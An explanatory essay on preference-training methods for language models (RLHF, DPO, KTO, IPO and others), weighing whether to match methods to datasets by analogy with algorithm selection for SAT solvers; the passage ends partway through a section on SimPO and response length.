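# Should alignment training methods be matched to the dataset or kept general?

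## Preference training and the choice between one method and many

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue a web page fluently but can still be a poor assistant, because answering requests is a different task. Developers therefore train it further, in stages known together as post-training. Preference training is one family of these stages. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes the language model more likely to write responses like the better one.

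Several dozen preference-training procedures now exist. A developer can use one for every dataset or examine each dataset and choose a procedure that suits it. Understanding the consequences of this choice requires knowing what the data contain and how the procedures use them.

### From a prompt to a label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected prompts, mostly from users of its programming interface. One sample prompt asks for a story about a wise frog. For a prompt like that, a partly trained model writes four to nine stories, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Each pair of stories in the ranking gives one comparison, so four stories give six comparisons and nine give 36. In one pair, the contractor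 may have ranked a story with a proper ending above one that trails off. For each pair, the dataset keeps the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "win") and the other response y_l (l for "lose").

A preference label contains less information than it seems to. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the preferred response only has to beat the alternatives beside it, so both frog stories may be bad. Labelers often record how strongly they prefer a response, sometimes on an eight-point scale, but developers then discard the strength and keep only which response was better. Labelers also disagree with one another. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so in roughly a quarter of cases a different labeler would have chosen differently.

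The judge can be a person, a model or a program. Strong models now label most of the data for DPO, a method described below, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Responses are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if they came from another model, a person or a much earlier version of the model.

### Turning comparisons into scores

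A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts comparisons into scores. It gives every response a number r, its reward, and ties the rewards to the chance that a labeler prefers one response to another:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the finished frog story has a reward of 2 and the unfinished one a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will pick the finished story 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises that to 95, and a difference of zero gives an even split. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction because only the difference enters the formula, and DPO depends on this property.

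The model scores all responses to a prompt on a single scale from worse to better. But real preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators can want different things, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey of the field, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists many factors that the score combines, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

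### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, people write good responses to prompts, about 13,000 in InstructGPT's case, and the developer adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. Training minimizes the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. This loss has no term that lowers the probability of any particular bad response.

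Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two stages. In the first, the developer takes a copy of the SFT model, replaces the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, and trains this reward model on the preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). If the reward model gives the preferred frog story a 2 and the other a 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the preferred story's score relative to the other's.

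In the second stage the language model, which in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning is the policy, writes responses to prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation, accurate for the sort of text it learned from, and a policy under pressure to score well will drift towards text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

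r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write some response, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. The average of the logarithm of this likelihood ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

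Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. However, the training procedure takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that PPO uses to estimate future reward. The policy must also generate new responses at every step.

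### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can optimize the same objective without the reward model or the reinforcement learning. It built on a known result that, for any reward function, one formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the penalty.

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

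That is, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The trouble lies in Z(x), a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too large to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

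Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model. Z depends on the prompt alone, so both frog stories carry the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it, just as adding ten to both rewards made no difference earlier. The remainder contains only quantities that a developer can compute, and it gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

−log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

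DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy also serves as one. A response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response, y_w, relative to the rejected response, y_l, and takes larger steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

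A smaller β lets the same label move the policy further from the reference model. For the policy's implied rewards to predict with 73% probability that the finished frog story is preferred, the expression inside σ must equal 1. At β = 0.5, the policy must raise the odds of the finished story over the unfinished one about 7-fold relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1, it must raise them by a factor of about 22,000. Factors of this size are less outlandish than they look, because the probability of a whole story is a product over hundreds of tokens.

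Plain DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score text that the policy has just written. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical treatment, advises against DPO where the pairs cover the possible answers poorly. The DPO loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses. If the policy halves the probability of the finished story and cuts that of the unfinished one to a tenth, the loss goes down even though the preferred response has become less likely. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that no labeler saw.

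### The variants after 2023

DPO appeared in May 2023. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, people didn't find data and settings that made it work until that autumn, and then open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research. Many of the papers that followed changed the loss by a line or so. IPO uses a squared loss, SimPO drops the reference model, and KTO accepts single responses marked good or bad. Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) lists twenty members of the DPO family and puts 51 post-training algorithms into one software framework. New losses are still appearing, and *ξ-DPO* (May 2026) again reports superior performance for one.

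Each paper tends to test its proposal on its own base models, datasets and benchmarks, so the reported gains cannot be used to rank the methods. Some of the gains may come from weak baselines. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) suggests that earlier work may not have tuned its baselines carefully enough. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO scored within 0.05 points of one another when each used its best settings. Li found no variant that beat plain DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

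Methods that tie on average can still differ greatly in particular cases. One loss might do better on noisy labels and another on clean ones, and an average over both would hide the difference. This raises the question of which method to use when, and Raheja and Pochhi complain that the proliferation of methods has left practitioners without clear guidance on it.

### Three policies

Developers can answer that question with three different policies, in the everyday sense of a standing rule.

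The first policy is to use one method for all data. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) is a small example. It tried IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two tasks that involve generating Amazon reviews, found no consistent gain over DPO, and used DPO in every later experiment without repeating the comparison. Under a general policy, researchers do not compare methods again for each new dataset.

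The second option is to choose among existing methods based on the properties of the data, without changing the methods' losses. Raheja and Pochhi offer a hand-written table that maps a developer's situation to a method. For limited or biased data, it strongly recommends PPO and marks DPO as unsuitable. For diverse, high-quality data, it strongly recommends DPO and SimPO. The table is advice condensed from published results and theory, and it has not been validated on new datasets. Programs that solve hard combinatorial problems have made this kind of choice automatically for decades, using a trained selector to pick from a set of candidate solvers.

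A third group of researchers builds a new loss to suit the type of data. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) defined a broad mathematical family of losses and used evolutionary search to look for ones specialised to noisy or mixed-quality preference data. They ran the search on simulated robot tasks where the true reward is known.

A learned loss can be used as a general method. Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model propose loss functions, tested them, and fed the scores back to prompt further proposals. The best result, DiscoPOP, also did well on tasks outside the search, and a developer could adopt it as the one method for everything.

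### Methods and settings

All three policies concern the method, meaning the form of the loss and whether training uses a fixed file of responses or new ones from the model being trained. Settings are the numbers inside a method, chiefly β and the learning rate, which fixes the size of each update. They can also have a large effect. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) held the DPO loss fixed and varied only these two numbers. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations ended up about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, and a gap of that size means that the best version would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, which is a 73.3% win rate and nearly the same reward gap as between the two frog stories. The worst settings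 made the model worse than the SFT model it started from.

A comparison of two methods at a single untuned setting may therefore mostly reflect the settings. Mahadik and colleagues also found that good settings did not carry over from one preference dataset to another, so even a developer who only uses DPO has reason to adapt its settings to the data.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, built this adaptation into training by varying β from batch to batch according to the gap in quality between the two responses in each pair. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut their model's win rate from 42% to 33% when the responses were close in quality, but raising β helped when they were far apart. The line between tuning one method to the data, as they did, and switching methods is partly a convention. Alfano and colleagues' family contains both DPO and ORPO as special cases, so someone working within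 it can turn one into the other by changing a setting.

### Prediction and outside checks

Preference training is one of the main ways developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, so the choice between one method and many is more than an engineering question about benchmark scores. This raises two worries.

One consideration is whether developers can predict how the trained model will behave. A preference pair is evidence about only two responses, and the method largely determines what happens to the probability of all the others. Two methods can score equally well and still affect the model differently. In *A Practical Analysis*, SimPO diverged further from the SFT model than length-normalised DPO did, although their best scores were about the same. A developer who uses one method throughout can at least apply experience from one model to the next, while a developer who switches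 methods with the data may meet unfamiliar side effects each time. But a single method can also have unexpected effects when the data violate its assumptions, so using the same method throughout is not enough to make a model's behaviour predictable.

The other worry is whether outsiders can check how a developer trained a model. Under a one-method policy, they need to know the loss, the settings and the data. If the developer instead chooses the method to fit the dataset, they also need the developer's measurements and the rule for choosing a method from them, and they cannot repeat the measurements without the dataset. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

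## How algorithm selection works in combinatorial optimization

Researchers working on hard combinatorial problems had to choose between one method and many long before preference training existed. Solving a combinatorial problem means finding a good choice among a vast number of discrete possibilities, as in drawing up a timetable or routing a fleet of lorries. Propositional satisfiability (SAT) is a prominent example.

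A SAT problem is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example, the clauses "a or b", "not a or c", and "not b or not c" are all satisfied when a and c are true and b is false. A person can try all eight settings of three variables, but 300 variables have more possible settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some lists of clauses have no solution. Engineers translate scheduling problems and checks on hardware designs into this form and pass them to a program called a solver.

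A tree-search solver fixes one variable at a time, backs up when it meets a contradiction, and can eventually prove that no solution exists. A local-search solver starts with every variable set and flips variables to reduce the number of violated clauses. It can be very fast on randomly generated problems, but it can never prove that a problem has no solution. Someone with a new problem therefore has to choose a solver, usually without knowing whether the problem has a solution.

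### Rice's model

In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975, usually cited in the version published in 1976), Rice put this decision into a general form that researchers still use. His model has five parts, and the last column below gives their equivalents in preference training.

| Part of the model | In SAT | In preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Instance, x | One list of clauses | One preference dataset |
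| Features, f(x) | Numbers of clauses and variables, and similar measurements | Label noise, quality mix, pairing, coverage |
| Algorithms | Solvers | DPO, KTO, RLHF and other methods |
| Performance measure, p | Time taken to reach an answer | Quality of the trained model |
| Selection mapping, S | Rule that picks a solver from the features | Rule that picks a method from the features |

For an instance x, the selector runs the algorithm S(f(x)). The task is to find the mapping S with the best average p(S(f(x)), x) over the instances. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) includes a probability distribution over instances in its definition because that average depends on which instances occur. A mapping that is excellent for one distribution may therefore be poor for another.

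Using one algorithm for everything is a special case in which the selector S ignores the features. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) call this per-set selection in *Automated Algorithm Selection* and point out that solver competitions do it when they name an overall winner. A developer who tries several preference methods and uses the best one for every dataset is also doing per-set selection.

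Rice called the choice of features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of algorithm selection. Kotthoff (2012) quotes this remark in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* and adds that if the features do not distinguish the kinds of problem, there is little hope of finding even a good mapping from problems to algorithms. He also notes that most work in the field examines which algorithm does best but not why. A faster solver is useful even without an explanation, but explanations matter more to a developer who wants to predict how a trained model will behave.

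### Early portfolios

Practical selectors took more than two decades to appear. Meanwhile, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, borrowed the idea of a portfolio from finance. Investors reduce risk by spreading money over several shares, and programmers can similarly reduce the risk of a very long run by running several algorithms side by side and stopping when one finishes. This kind of portfolio needs no features or predictions, but it uses more computing power.

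In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, a 1990s study that went online later, Gomes and Selman (2013) tested when a mixture of algorithms is worthwhile. They compared four versions of a tree search for completing a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. The versions differed in how they chose the next cell and the value to try in it. In many cases one version was better at every point of the running-time distribution, so a mixture gave no benefit.

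Using two algorithms together may not help, even when they have different strengths. On an empty 20-by-20 grid, one version was more likely to finish within the first five backtracks and another did better on longer searches, but a mixture was often not the best portfolio. With two processors, running two copies of the version that was better on long searches gave the shortest average search. With 20 processors, running 20 copies of the other version was best, because at least one copy was likely to finish early. A mixture gave a shorter average search only at an intermediate size, with five processors, and at slightly greater risk.

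### SATzilla step by step

Researchers at the University of British Columbia built the selector that made the approach famous. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes the version they entered in the 2007 SAT Competition.

Most of the work took place before the competition. The team gathered 4,811 problems from earlier contests and chose seven solvers, each of them the best on some subset of problems. They ran the solvers with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run and measured 48 features of the problems. For each solver they then fitted a formula of the form

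predicted log running time = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of selected features and products of pairs of features, and w is a list of weights. The method, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large weights. The team predicted the logarithm of the running time because running times on hard problems of the same size range from milliseconds to weeks.

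Some runs were stopped at the 1,200-second limit, so their true times were unknown but longer. Recording them as 1,200 seconds would make hard problems look easier than they are. The team instead replaced each of these times with the formula's own estimate of the full run time, refitted the formula, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled.

Finally, they tried every subset of the seven solvers and kept the one that gave the best selector on problems held back for this purpose. Removing a solver sometimes helped because the predictions were imperfect, and the selector could no longer choose that solver by mistake.

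SATzilla handles a new problem as follows.

1. **Pre-solving.** It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds without examining the problem. On randomly generated problems, five seconds of a tree-search solver and two seconds of a local-search solver disposed of about 63% of the cases.
2. **Feature computation.** It measures the problem, for at most 60 seconds. Some features are simple counts, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. Others come from short trial runs of a solver.
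3. **Prediction.** It puts the features into each solver's formula and obtains a predicted running time.
4. **Choice.** It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next on the list.
5. **Backup.** If the features take too long or the computation fails, it skips the predictions and runs a fixed backup solver. This happened on 19% of the industrial problems.

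An early version of SATzilla placed second in two categories and third in another in 2003. In 2007, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze against more than 30 solvers. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) records further first places in 2009 and 2012.

The size of SATzilla's advantage depended on the type of problem. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, it was more than three times as fast on average as its best component solver on random problems, but only about 23% faster on industrial ones. On a mixture of all types, it averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for the best single solver. These figures exclude the roughly one third of problems that none of the seven solvers could finish in time.

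### Measuring how much a selector gains

Beating every single solver does not show how much of the possible improvement a selector has captured. Researchers therefore compare it with two reference points. The single best solver (SBS) is the portfolio member with the best average result, and the virtual best solver (VBS) is an imaginary selector that always makes the right choice at no cost. The standard score is the share of the distance between them that the real selector covers:

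gap closed = (selector − SBS) / (VBS − SBS)

An invented example with three solvers and four problems shows how it works. The entries are running times in seconds.

| Problem | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | VBS | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 20 | 20 (A) |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 (A) |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 (B) |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 (B) |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 65 | 15 | 25 |

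Solver A has the lowest average, so it is the SBS. A developer who kept only A would discard solver C, which has the worst average but is the best choice for problem 4. The selector picks the best solver for three problems, but for problem 4 it picks B, which takes 40 seconds longer than C. It closes (25 − 40) / (15 − 40) = 0.6 of the gap.

Now suppose that measuring the features takes five seconds per problem. The selector's average rises to 30 and it closes 0.4 of the gap. If the features take 20 seconds, the average is 45 and the score is −0.2, so the user would do better to run A every time. (Lindauer and colleagues print the share of the gap that remains, so in their tables a perfect selector scores 0.)

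Some mistakes add more running time than others. Choosing A over B on problem 4 adds ten seconds, while choosing B over A on problem 2 adds 70. A selector can therefore pick the faster algorithm more often than another selector does and still have a worse average running time. In a related result, *GraphBench* (2025), which uses solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, found that the formula representation that gave the best running-time predictions did not give the best selector.

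For real solvers, the gap between the single best solver (SBS) and a perfect choice for each problem can be wide. Bischl and colleagues found that the best of the 35 entrants in one track of the 2014 SAT Competition solved 77% of the 300 problems, while a perfect choice for each problem would have solved 92%. They also built ASlib, a public library of selection tasks with recorded running times, so that researchers can test a selector without running any solvers. On its 17 tasks, the best of seven standard selectors closed 65% of the gap on average. Its results ranged from 1% to 91%, and some of the other selectors did worse than the SBS on certain tasks. The average probably overstates how well selection works in general, because most of the tasks came from publications that reported gains from it.

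One task in Lindauer and colleagues' 2017 competition, choosing among 30 machine-learning algorithms for each of 105 datasets, is much closer to preference training. A perfect selector would have improved on the single best algorithm by a factor of only 1.02, compared with factors of between 10 and about 400 for tasks scored by running time. These factors are not directly comparable, because an accuracy of 90% cannot improve tenfold, whereas a running time can shrink a hundredfold. But a developer choosing a training method is trying to improve a quality score, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what to expect.

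### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Advocates of matching methods to data sometimes appeal to a no-free-lunch theorem that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers algorithms that search for a good solution by testing candidates one at a time. It assumes that there are finitely many candidates and possible scores, and that every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely. Under these assumptions, any two algorithms that never test a candidate twice have the same chance of getting any given sequence of scores, so they perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

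With two candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, there are four possible problems. Each candidate scores 1 in two of them, so it makes no difference which one an algorithm tests first. The first score also doesn't help predict the other. The same holds for larger cases, because under the theorem's assumption the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest.

A selector together with its portfolio is also an algorithm. As Kotthoff points out, the no free lunch theorem would therefore apply to it too, and losses on some problems would cancel its gains on others. So the theorem is not an argument for selection, even though it implies that no single algorithm can be best everywhere.

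Selection can work in practice because the theorem's assumption fails. Kerschke and colleagues explain that nearly all search problems of interest have compact descriptions, so they cannot produce every possible assignment of scores. Real problems have structure that an algorithm can exploit, and some algorithms are best on far more of them than others. Kerschke and colleagues therefore call it a mistake to attribute the different strengths of real solvers to the theorem. Those strengths are an experimental finding about particular solvers and problems. Likewise, the theorem gives no reason to think that noisy and clean datasets need different losses in preference training, and only experiments can show whether they do.

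### Testing the analogy with preference training

Kerschke and colleagues expect large gains from algorithm selection when the algorithms have complementary strengths and when informative features take little computation. Building SATzilla also required many training instances and a clear score. Preference training meets some of these conditions much better than others.

A long list of methods doesn't guarantee complementary strengths. When Bischl and colleagues kept only the algorithms in each portfolio that contributed to the selector's performance, the 31 solvers for one set of random SAT problems shrank to two. Many of the DPO variants may be just as redundant, though their similar average scores don't prove it. Selection is so valuable in SAT because the wrong solver may never finish, whereas a reasonable but second-best preference method still produces a usable model with a somewhat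 lower score.

The time needed to measure features is less of an obstacle. In SAT, this time counts against the selector because performance is scored by time. SATzilla's features took about 3 seconds on average for random problems and 14 for industrial ones, and *GraphBench* found that selection became more worthwhile as solvers received more time, since the features then used a smaller share of it. Training a language model takes so much computation that counting response lengths or checking for duplicate pairs adds almost nothing. Other properties take more work to measure, and estimating label noise may require people to judge some of the comparisons again. It is harder to establish whether any of these measurements predict which method will do best.

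The analogy is weakest in the supply of training instances. SATzilla's designers needed at most 4,811 × 7 = 33,677 solver runs of up to 20 minutes each. These runs took at most about 470 processor-days, or less than five days on their cluster of 55 two-processor machines. They could repeat any run with little computing time.

In preference training, each instance is a whole dataset and each run trains a language model. Each method's settings also need tuning on each dataset, because Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not carry over from one dataset to another. A modest study of five methods on 100 datasets, with ten settings per method, would need 5,000 training runs for a single base model. It would also need 100 preference datasets that differ in the relevant ways. A selector trained on only a few datasets can easily learn patterns peculiar to them and fail on new ones.

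A developer could train a model with every candidate method and keep the best one, rather than predict which method will win. This is like running all the solvers in parallel. With five methods, it takes five times as much compute as training once, and it works only if the developer can tell which finished model is best.

Even in SAT, it is hard to find a clear score. The 2007 competition awarded points by a complicated formula that divided prizes among the solvers that succeeded on each problem. In a simulated contest on random problems, the original SATzilla, which selects for short running times, solved 85% of the problems, while the best-scoring single solver solved 67% but earned more points. SATzilla's total was only 87% of that solver's. Xu and colleagues then built a version that predicted points directly and also had local-search solvers in its portfolio, and it earned 144% of the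 single solver's points. Designers build a selector to optimize a particular measure, and if that measure doesn't match the one used to judge it, the mismatch can hide the selector's strengths or reward the wrong choice.

For a language model, the performance measure might be its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins according to a human or AI judge. Win rate may not capture honesty or behaviour on rare and dangerous requests. If a training method raises the win rate by making answers longer and more flattering, a selector trained on win rates will learn to choose that method.

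SAT answers can be checked independently, a further safeguard that preference training lacks. When a solver reports a solution, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the clauses, as with the three clauses at the start of this section. When a solver reports that no solution exists, it can log a proof, and a separate program can verify each step. Neither check depends on which solver produced the answer, so a bad choice of solver wastes time but cannot make the checker accept a false answer.

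A trained model comes with no such certificate. Developers can test it on thousands of prompts, but the tests prove nothing about the prompts they leave out. If an unsuitable training method has made the model unreliable in some rare situation, the model may still pass every test and be released. Unlike users of a SAT solver, who can ignore how a selector reached its decision, people who rely on a language model therefore have a reason to care how its developer chose the training method.

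### The effect on new solvers

The success of selectors led to conflict with the people who wrote the solvers. Bischl and colleagues, who build selectors themselves, report the complaint that selectors' overwhelming victories made it harder for new standalone solvers to get the attention they deserved, which could create resentment among the solvers' developers. From 2013, the SAT competitions excluded entries that explicitly combined more than two component algorithms. The organizers later gave such entries a special track.

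Xu and colleagues see the effect on solver design differently. They think the older habit of keeping only the solver with the best average performance led researchers to neglect algorithms that were excellent on a few kinds of problem, and that a portfolio gives those algorithms a use. SATzilla also improves whenever one of its components does. Both views can be right, since a selector makes specialized solvers more useful but is listed at the top of the results under its own name.

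Standalone solvers have continued to improve. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes an AI system that repeatedly rewrote the code of SAT solvers and tested the results on problems from the 2024 competition. Its best solvers then beat the gold and silver medallists of the 2025 competition on that year's problems. A new solver like this can join a portfolio, or it can outperform the existing members so consistently that choosing between them adds little. Similarly, a better general-purpose preference loss could become another option for a selector of training methods, or it could make the selector largely unnecessary.

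## What each preference method assumes about its data

A selector gains nothing unless its candidate methods do best on different data. The formulas of the preference methods give some reason to expect this, because one loss can push hard on a pair that another barely touches. Many of these losses depend on a single quantity, the margin:

h = log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

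The margin is zero before training, when the policy equals the reference model. It grows as training raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. With z = β · h, the DPO loss is −log σ(z). *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) describes a family of methods whose losses differ only in the function of z. IPO uses (z − 1/2)², and the older method SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z).

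The slope of the function determines how strongly a training step widens a pair's margin. For DPO, the size of the slope is σ(−z), which is 0.98 at z = −4 (where the policy has moved firmly against the label), 0.5 at the start of training (z = 0), and 0.02 at z = 4. It never reaches zero, so another pass over the same pair always widens the margin a little more.

### Choices that the data format forces

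The format of the data and the available memory can rule out some methods without any statistical analysis. For example, a company that has collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users, with one rated response per prompt, cannot compute the DPO loss, because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Data it needs | Reference model in memory |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, APO | Pairs | Yes |
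| SimPO, ORPO, CPO | Pairs | No |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes |
| RLHF | Pairs, plus new responses from the policy | Yes |

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky optimization for single ratings. They took the idea from prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For one response, let r = log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], and let z₀ be an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss is

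- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad one

Training raises r for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. If the policy moves away from the reference model indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain on good responses. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between the numbers of good and bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of good responses is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With 1,000 good responses, 10,000 bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. When they discarded 90% of the good responses from a dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on the rest still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, also uses KTO and describes it as robust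 to such imbalance.

A developer can easily convert pairs to ratings by marking each preferred response good and each rejected one bad. Ratings can be converted to pairs only when two responses to the same prompt have different ratings. So a developer with ratings may have to use KTO, while one with pairs can choose between KTO and a method that uses pairs, depending on statistical properties of the data.

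### KTO and contradictory labels

Converting pairs to ratings is crude, because the preferred response may also be bad. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same model with KTO and with DPO on the same AI-labelled pairs, the KTO version scored 53.5% on a set of mathematics problems and the DPO version scored 40.0%.

Part of their explanation is how hard each method pushes the policy on a given example. With u = β(r − z₀), KTO's push is proportional to σ(u) · σ(−u), a bell-shaped curve that equals 0.25 at u = 0 and falls to 0.02 at u = 4 or u = −4. Suppose the unfinished frog story is labeled "good" by mistake, and the policy already gives it a very low probability. KTO then barely changes the policy, while DPO pushes hardest on this kind of example. But an unlikely response with a "good" label may also be correct and difficult to learn, and KTO barely changes the policy in that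 case either. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when there is a lot of either.

Their experiments support this rule only indirectly, because they did not vary the noise. They attribute KTO's good results on human data to disagreement between annotators, and its good results on AI-labelled data to noise in AI feedback. Because this explanation fits both results, developers can't use it to determine how much noise is enough to switch.

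Another theorem in the KTO paper concerns contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer story A to story B, and β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write B, the trained policy still writes B more often, even though most labelers prefer A. A KTO update also increases A's likelihood relative to B's, but the theorem does not establish that KTO would make A more likely than B by the end of training.

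### IPO and labels that look certain

Clean labels cause a different problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined pairs on which the labels always agree. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability. This holds for every β, even though β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

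Labels can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer the finished frog story but the developer asks only one person, the dataset shows no disagreement. Even with three labelers, there is a 51% chance that all three pick the finished story. Hidden disagreement of this kind is common because most pairs in a typical dataset have only one label.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the margin a finite target. In the notation that *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) also uses, the loss is

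( h − 1/(2β) )²

IPO's push on the margin shrinks as the margin approaches its target of 1/(2β) and reverses beyond it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training raises the odds of the preferred response about 148-fold and then stops. At β = 0.5 the target is 1, and the odds rise only 2.7-fold. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the best IPO policy assigns the preferred one a probability of 99% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 51% at β = 10. The best DPO policy assigns it 100% at all three settings.

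Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations with three possible responses and 18,000 training steps, but did not train a language model. Developers usually train on preference data for only one or a few passes, which also limits how far DPO can move the model. The Amazon review experiments mentioned earlier found no consistent gain from IPO. RLHF may suffer less from unanimous labels because, in practice, reward models underfit them and give finite scores.

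A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO measures its target relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. With a target of 5, the IPO loss reaches zero while the policy is still about 20 (e³) times as likely to write the rejected response. IPO therefore suits pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly or nearly so.

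These results complicate the advice to use DPO when labels are clean. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which covers work up to September 2025, also recommend DPO for well-defined tasks with clear preference boundaries. Clean labels help DPO rank responses correctly, but they remove the limit on how far the trained model moves from the reference model. Whether DPO suits such data depends on how much the developer cares about that distance, so a selector that scores methods only on ranking accuracy would not account for this drawback.

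### SimPO and response length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the total rises by 1 for a 100-token story and by 4 for a 400-token story. DPO uses this total without dividing by length, so when labelers tend to prefer longer answers, it can fit their labels through small changes spread over many tokens. Raheja and Pochhi explain that people and reward models favour longer responses even at equal quality, and that DPO training on such labels encourages wordiness.

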